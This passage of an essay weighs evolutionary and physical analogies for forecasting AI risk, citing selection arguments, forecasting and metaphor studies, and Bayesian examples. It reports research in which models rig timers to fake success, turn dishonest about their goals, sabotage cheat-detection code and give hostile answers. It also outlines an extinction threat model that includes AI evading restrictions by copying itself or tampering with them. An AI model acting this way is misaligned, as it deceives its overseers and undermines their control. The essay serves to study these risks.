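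His critics replied that natural selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows, as the last equation shows. If something cuts everyone's number of offspring by 10 percent, $f_A$, $f_B$ and $\bar f$ all shrink by the same factor and $\Delta p$ stays the same. A gene that gives its carriers a small advantage while harming the whole species can therefore keep spreading until the species dies out. By this standard, people who choose to have fewer children than they could afford are failing badly.

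Cannell answers that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure, because they have not gone extinct. But nobody can settle whether humans are a success or a failure, because evolution has no intentions to compare with the outcome. Byrnes makes the same point about Ev, since whether she would be pleased if people replaced DNA with another molecule depends on what we decide she wanted. Developers do have intentions, and they would want to know whether a system fulfills them, not whether it becomes numerous.

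Mowshowitz notes that groups with little interest in reproduction, such as monastic orders, used to stay small. Culture now changes much faster than genes can respond, and most countries have fewer births than they need to maintain their populations. Selection may eventually reverse this, but it would take many generations, whereas developers can retrain a model in weeks if they notice the problem and still control the model.

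### Breeding and running wild

So far, evolution has served as a comparison, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI models differ, companies copy the successful ones, and new models inherit features from old ones. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, Hendrycks expected competition to favor selfish AI.

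Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Selfishness results from blind selection, in which nobody decides who reproduces. Hendrycks therefore needs more than those conditions to reach his conclusion.

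Boudry and Friederich also list ways in which AI development is less Darwinian than life in the wild. Engineers make large, deliberate changes rather than small, random ones. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so one model can draw on several lineages. People decide which models to copy, and GPT-5 did not come from GPT-4 competing with its rivals in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich argue that a competitive market need not reward recklessness. Air travel, for example, became much safer under competition because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed failures in Pan Am's security, the legal costs helped to bankrupt the airline. They concede that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its makers understand it poorly. But plant breeders didn't understand genes either, and they still decided which plants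 to grow, even though they sometimes got poisonous potatoes.

This is a convincing argument against the claim that selection makes AI selfish by default. But it is less reassuring than it may seem, because breeders can select only for what they notice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The company had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training, and the update had done well in user trials. OpenAI directed the process deliberately, but the process still favored a trait the company did not want.

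An AI that understood the selection criteria might also pretend to meet them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what Hendrycks set out to explain. They're right that natural selection would not be the cause in that case. But reinforcement learning could produce the unwanted goal instead, and the AI would be just as dangerous.

The discussion resumed in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, which distinguished "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such AI could evolve much faster than living things because it could inherit what earlier systems learned and improve by design. Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete control over the reproduction of AI systems.

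In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agrees that everything depends on who controls reproduction but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than its proponents suggest. Developers already use cycles of variation and selection to improve prompts and whole models. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts this as domestication because people set the tests and decide what to keep. Müller and colleagues (2026) respond in *Reply to Boudry* with the precautionary principle that a lack of certainty is no reason to delay when the damage could be irreversible. This is a reason to act early, but it doesn't show how close AI is to escaping control. Evolution is more than an analogy here, because natural selection would apply directly to AI systems if they began to copy themselves without permission and with variation.

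The table lists the causes of the mismatch between what evolution selected for and what people want.

| Cause in evolution | Training on examples | Reinforcement learning | Selection among products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only results count | No, every word brings a correction | Often | Mostly, though developers also inspect models |
| The learner has no concept of the target | At first | Usually not, after training on text | Usually not |
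| Nothing corrects the mind while it learns | No | No | Yes, but developers can retrain it |
| Conditions later change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody decides what gets copied | No | No | Only if systems copy themselves |

### Models that cheat

Researchers can now study the mismatch in AI directly. In June 2025, METR reported that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, sometimes cheated on programming tasks. For example, when METR asked it to make a program run faster, it might alter the timer so that the program only seemed fast. It cheated in about 30 percent of runs on one set of research tasks and in less than 1 percent on a broader set. When METR asked about the cheating, the model replied that users would not want it.

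Such cheating probably earned rewards during training. If so, the model was doing what training had selected for, as Sotala would expect, and the developers had measured the wrong thing. People who use contraception, by contrast, satisfy a drive while avoiding the result that selection favored. The equation for reinforcement learning predicts cheating wherever cheating scores well, so the prediction doesn't require an analogy to evolution.

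In other experiments, models developed unwanted behavior that nobody had rewarded. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also became dishonest about its goals and cooperated with people who had harmful aims. In 12 percent of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant to help researchers detect cheating.

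Jan Betley and colleagues had found a similar effect in early 2025, in work published in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to a selection of questions unrelated to code.

These results support the broad warning that training can produce goals or habits its designers didn't choose, but the details don't look like evolution. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the hostile answers disappeared. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other bad behavior mostly went away. The model seems to learn something about what kind of character it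 is from the meaning of its actions. Genes don't depend on what anyone said about why an ancestor behaved as it did, so nobody could have predicted this remedy from human evolution.

The analogy is therefore no longer needed for present models. Soares's prediction is about more capable models, and he says in advance that good behavior before the sharp left turn would not reassure him. Pope replies that alignment methods have so far kept working as models improved. Mowshowitz objects that this assumes the future will resemble the past, when the disputed claim is that the methods will fail once models are more capable.

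Pope suggests making progress on this by applying a method for improving alignment and a method for improving abilities to the same model, then measuring whether the abilities method weakens the alignment method. Developers can repeat the test with each new generation of models to see whether the interference grows. A result from one generation might not hold for the next, but it would at least come from systems that developers train in much the same way as the next generation.

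## How much should an analogy change a forecast?

An analogy can support a conclusion and still deserve very little weight. Researchers can measure how well people forecast with analogies by asking about events whose outcomes are on record. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong (2004) collected 106 expert forecasts and 169 novice forecasts of decisions in eight real conflicts. Experts who relied on their own judgment did little better than the novices.

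*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) then tested a more methodical procedure. Each expert listed past conflicts that resembled the one in question, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator calculated a forecast from these answers. Experts using the procedure were right 46 percent of the time, while unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Unaided experts often think of analogies too, so the gain probably comes from using them systematically.

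Experts who could name at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time. That experience was not randomly assigned, however, and people who know more past conflicts may be better forecasters for other reasons. Letting experts work together did not help. In related tests, forecasts based on students acting out the parties' roles were right 62 percent of the time, so simulating the conflict did at least as well as recalling similar ones.

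These experts were comparing one human conflict with another. No comparable record exists for AI forecasts based on analogies with magnets or reactors, and the experts' accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate those forecasts would be.

### How far a metaphor moves people

Some writers call something an "explosion" or a "phase transition" without presenting the analogy as an argument. If the words alone change people's minds, readers may give the analogy weight without evaluating it.

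Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the others that it was a virus infecting it. Both reports gave the same statistics. When asked what the city should do, 74 percent of the beast group suggested measures such as more police and harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent of the virus group. In another experiment, the two reports differed by a single word, and the figures were 71 and 54 percent. The difference disappeared when people only had to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. Very few participants said the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

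Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, 2014) ran four experiments, the largest with 1,026 people, and added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". They found no effect of the metaphor. In the two experiments that asked for people's views beforehand, reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever wording they read.

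Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five possible answers, neighborhood watch programs, had changed its meaning. In 2011 people rated it as slightly closer to law enforcement than to social reform, but by 2014 they rated it as closer to reform. With the new classification, 34.0 percent of the people who read about a beast chose enforcement, compared with 29.6 percent of those who read about a virus. With the old classification the effect reversed, so the result is fragile. A new experiment with 521 people avoided the problem by offering only police patrols or school reform, and 61.0 percent of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of the virus group. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, also found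 an effect among 115 people, but only after excluding answers that gave equal weight to enforcement and reform.

The best overall estimate of how much metaphors change people's political views comes from *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019), which combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants that compared metaphorical messages with plain ones. On average, a metaphor moved views by only 0.11 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 54th percentile. The effect was 0.04 for metaphorical words alone and 0.22 when the whole message followed a metaphorical idea, such as treating an election as a race.

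Evidence on AI fits this pattern. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues had 718 Americans read about language models or recommendation systems, described in either human or neutral terms. The wording made little or no difference to their views on questions such as whether AI will replace workers. Another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe, including a passage that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. An occasional phrase like "critical mass" therefore probably does little harm, although nobody in this experiment read the same wording repeatedly over months. Readers have more reason to be careful when a writer bases a whole argument on the comparison.

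### How much one difference can cost

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how far an analogy should move someone. Take an invented forecaster who wonders whether AI research will run away like a chain reaction. Let $M$ be the claim that each improvement in software supplies nearly everything the next one needs, as each fission supplies neutrons for the next. She thinks a runaway, $R$, has a probability of 0.8 if $M$ is true and 0.1 if it is false. The reactor persuades her to give $M$ even odds, so

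$$P(R) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

If she had given $M$ no chance at all, her forecast would have been 0.10. The analogy has added 35 percentage points.

Now suppose that a company gives its researchers ten times as much help from AI but no more computing power for experiments, and progress hardly speeds up. (Anthropic's progress has in fact sped up, so this is only an illustration.) She would expect such a result with probability 0.1 if $M$ is true and 0.7 if it is false. Her odds on $M$ fall from 1:1 to 1:7, which is a probability of 0.125. If the result matters to her forecast only through $M$, then

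$$P(R) = 0.125 \times 0.8 + 0.875 \times 0.1 \approx 0.19$$

The analogy now adds only 9 points, so one difference has taken away three quarters of its force.

More similarities don't necessarily restore any of it. For example, reactors and data centers both need a lot of cooling, but data centers would need it whether or not $M$ is true. Because that similarity is equally probable in both cases, it doesn't change the forecast, and neither would any number of others like it.

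### Who picks the analogies

The calculation starts from a single analogy, but how the forecaster found it matters. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* points out, in discussing legal reasoning, that any two things are alike in some respects. A forecaster who wants a particular conclusion can therefore usually find an analogy that supports it.

Suppose that twenty natural systems are fair comparisons for AI, and that the question is whether each has a one-half or a one-fifth chance of changing abruptly as it grows. If someone picks three at random and all three change abruptly, that is strong evidence for one-half. The probability of this result is 0.125 if the chance is one-half and 0.008 if it is one-fifth, a ratio of about 16. But an advocate could show the reader the same three examples after searching all twenty for abrupt changes. The probability that there are at least three to find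 is almost 1 if the chance is one-half and 0.79 if it is one-fifth, so the ratio is only about 1.3.

Steinhardt's collection of examples has this weakness. Green and Armstrong's procedure offers some protection, because the experts rate how similar each case is and someone else calculates the forecast, but it doesn't stop an expert from leaving out awkward cases. A critic can ask for those cases by asking which large systems with many interacting parts grew without changing abruptly.

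Several analogies may also provide only as much evidence as one. Comparisons of AI to boiling water, a magnet and a traffic jam may all depend on the assumption that interactions among AI's many parts can switch the whole system from one state to another. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10 percent and thinks each analogy makes abrupt change three times as likely relative to the alternative. She should multiply her odds by 27 and end at 75 percent if the analogies are independent, but multiply them by only 3 and end at 25 percent if they all depend entirely on the same assumption. Similarly, the theorem about black holes and fluids implies that success with any number of fluids cannot raise belief above a fixed limit. Steinhardt's comparison with biology is more independent of the others, because it concerns what an optimization process builds rather than how particles or cars interact.

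### When the source drops out

In the *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle discusses an Athenian who argues against going to war with neighboring Thebes because the Thebans' war against their neighbors, the Phocians, was bad. Aristotle divides this argument from example into two steps. The Phocian war supports a general rule that it is bad to fight one's neighbors, and the rule then applies to Athens and Thebes.

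If the Athenians already knew the rule about wars with neighbors, they wouldn't need the Phocian example. One war is poor evidence for a rule about all of them, so the main difficulty is establishing the rule. And if the Athenians had good information about the Theban army and its allies, even the rule might not add much.

A scientific analogy also stops adding evidence once researchers learn how the target works. The analogy with magnets helped researchers derive the binary perceptron's jump to perfect generalization, but now that they have the derivation, the fact that magnets also have phase transitions does not make the jump any more certain.

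Most questions about AI fall between these cases. Comparing AI models to magnets can suggest something new for researchers to measure, such as whether induction heads form more abruptly in larger models. Once they have the result, a forecaster should use it and stop counting the analogy as separate evidence.

### Which cases count as similar?

Forecasters disagree about what to do before such measurements exist. One approach is the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar cases rather than the details of the case at hand. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a group he belonged to in the 1970s that expected to finish writing a school textbook in about two years. A colleague then recalled that around 40 percent of similar groups had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years, and the book ended up taking eight.

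The record was a better guide than the group's plan because it included the effects of illness, quarrels and lost enthusiasm, which nobody had planned for. People who forecast the effects of AI from a detailed story about how it will develop can make the same mistake as the textbook writers, with less experience to correct them.

Yudkowsky rejects this approach for advanced AI. His 2008 essay *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, as summarized in *Seq Rerun Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (MinibearRex, 2012), argues that two things that look alike need not work the same way, and that studying one helps us understand the other only if they are similar at a deep level. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson later in 2008, Yudkowsky added that a trend becomes unreliable when its causes change. Computer chips improved at a fairly steady rate for decades while people designed them, but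 that rate may be a poor guide to how fast chips would improve if much faster machines designed them.

Hanson answered in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that whether a feature is deep or superficial depends on the question. A mask of similar texture and color is a good comparison for a hammer if someone is choosing a wall decoration, but not if they want to know how hard the hammer is to carry around. For some questions about AI, the best comparison may therefore be with earlier economic growth, even though computers and farms work very differently.

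Both accounts require knowing which features affect the outcome. In practice, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about what to trust when nobody knows. Hanson prefers general concepts that have worked in many past cases, and Yudkowsky prefers an explanation of how the new system works. Both approaches carry risks. A pattern that fitted the past well can still fail, as von Foerster's population formula did. As for Yudkowsky's approach, one reader of his essay complained that nobody had observed his "deep causes", so he could make them do whatever he pleased.

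Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI, argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the term "outside view" causes confusion. People use it for calculating how often something happened in a class of similar cases, but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, distrusting strange claims and drawing a loose analogy. Forecasting research gives good support to some of these methods, mainly the first, and the others gain credibility from sharing its name. Kokotajlo suggested dropping the term and naming the specific method.

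This is good advice, and it shows why Kahneman's example is hard to copy. His colleague knew of a fairly obvious class of similar groups and how their projects had turned out. An AI that could do all of its own research might belong with new technologies, new intelligent species or failed predictions of disaster, and each class leads to a different forecast. If two people can't agree on the class, past cases can't settle the argument. They would do better to argue about why they chose different classes.

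### Systems that nobody has built

Defenders of analogy can reply that sometimes it is the only evidence available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from archaeology. Moche clay pots from the Peruvian Andes have odd marks on their necks. Potters in Peru today use such marks to recognize their own work when several of them share a kiln, so archaeologists infer that the Moche marks probably showed ownership too. Archaeologists can't check this with the Moche potters, but some dispute that analogy is the only way to learn about the Moche.

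We can't observe future AI systems, just as we can't observe ancient potters, but an analogy isn't strong just because it's the only evidence. The argument from modern potters to ancient ones is fairly good because both practice the same craft in the same region. A magnet and a future AI system have much less in common. If the magnet analogy were our only evidence, we should stay close to the original forecast and remain very uncertain.

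Charles Darwin gave his best-known analogy only a little weight. In an 1860 letter, he wrote that the comparison with domestic breeding, together with what people knew of the struggle for existence, made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable". He then asked whether natural selection could explain a large number of facts. A reader of Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Failure by Analogy*, similarly defended analogies as a source of guesses to check, such as the guess that flapping wings might work on a flying machine because birds have them. Without such checks, according to the encyclopedia, a misleading analogy can persist because researchers produce data that conform to it.

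Some guesses about AI are too dangerous to check in this way. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether it is true. Because nobody should test it by experiment, they ask what a theoretical model would need to include.

They begin with an invented dispute about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model can help settle this even if it gets many details wrong, but it must represent the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the length of the flight. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's objection, however accurate it is otherwise.

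The argument for extinction is longer. People will describe their goals to the AI imperfectly, an AI with a slightly wrong goal will have reason to take the world apart for resources, people cannot survive that, and a sufficiently powerful AI will get around any restrictions. Each step imposes a condition on the model:

- Human concepts such as harm cannot be basic elements of the model. If the AI simply chooses between two actions called "help" and "harm", nobody can use the model to study how a description of a goal goes wrong.
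- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in its surroundings.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. A boat crash in a racing game is not enough, even if the captain presumably dies.
- The AI must have at least one realistic way around restrictions, such as copying itself, influencing other agents, tampering with the restrictions, or doing something its designers had not foreseen.

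In general, someone must also have designed or chosen the model as a reasonably accurate picture of the thing in question. Chess meets this condition as a model of the game people play, but not as a model of a war between two medieval kingdoms. For a rigorous proof, experts must also be able to work out which strategies in the model are nearly the best. A model too complicated for this can still be useful for experiments.

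A model must meet all these conditions to inform this argument, though meeting them does not guarantee that it will. A magnet fails most of them, since it has no goals to misdescribe and no people to harm. It can still inform an argument about whether many interacting parts can change state together, but it should not raise or lower anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction from misdescribed goals. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model that meets the conditions may be too complicated to analyze. If so, current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger even if it exists, and the failure of simple models to show it would not be reassuring.
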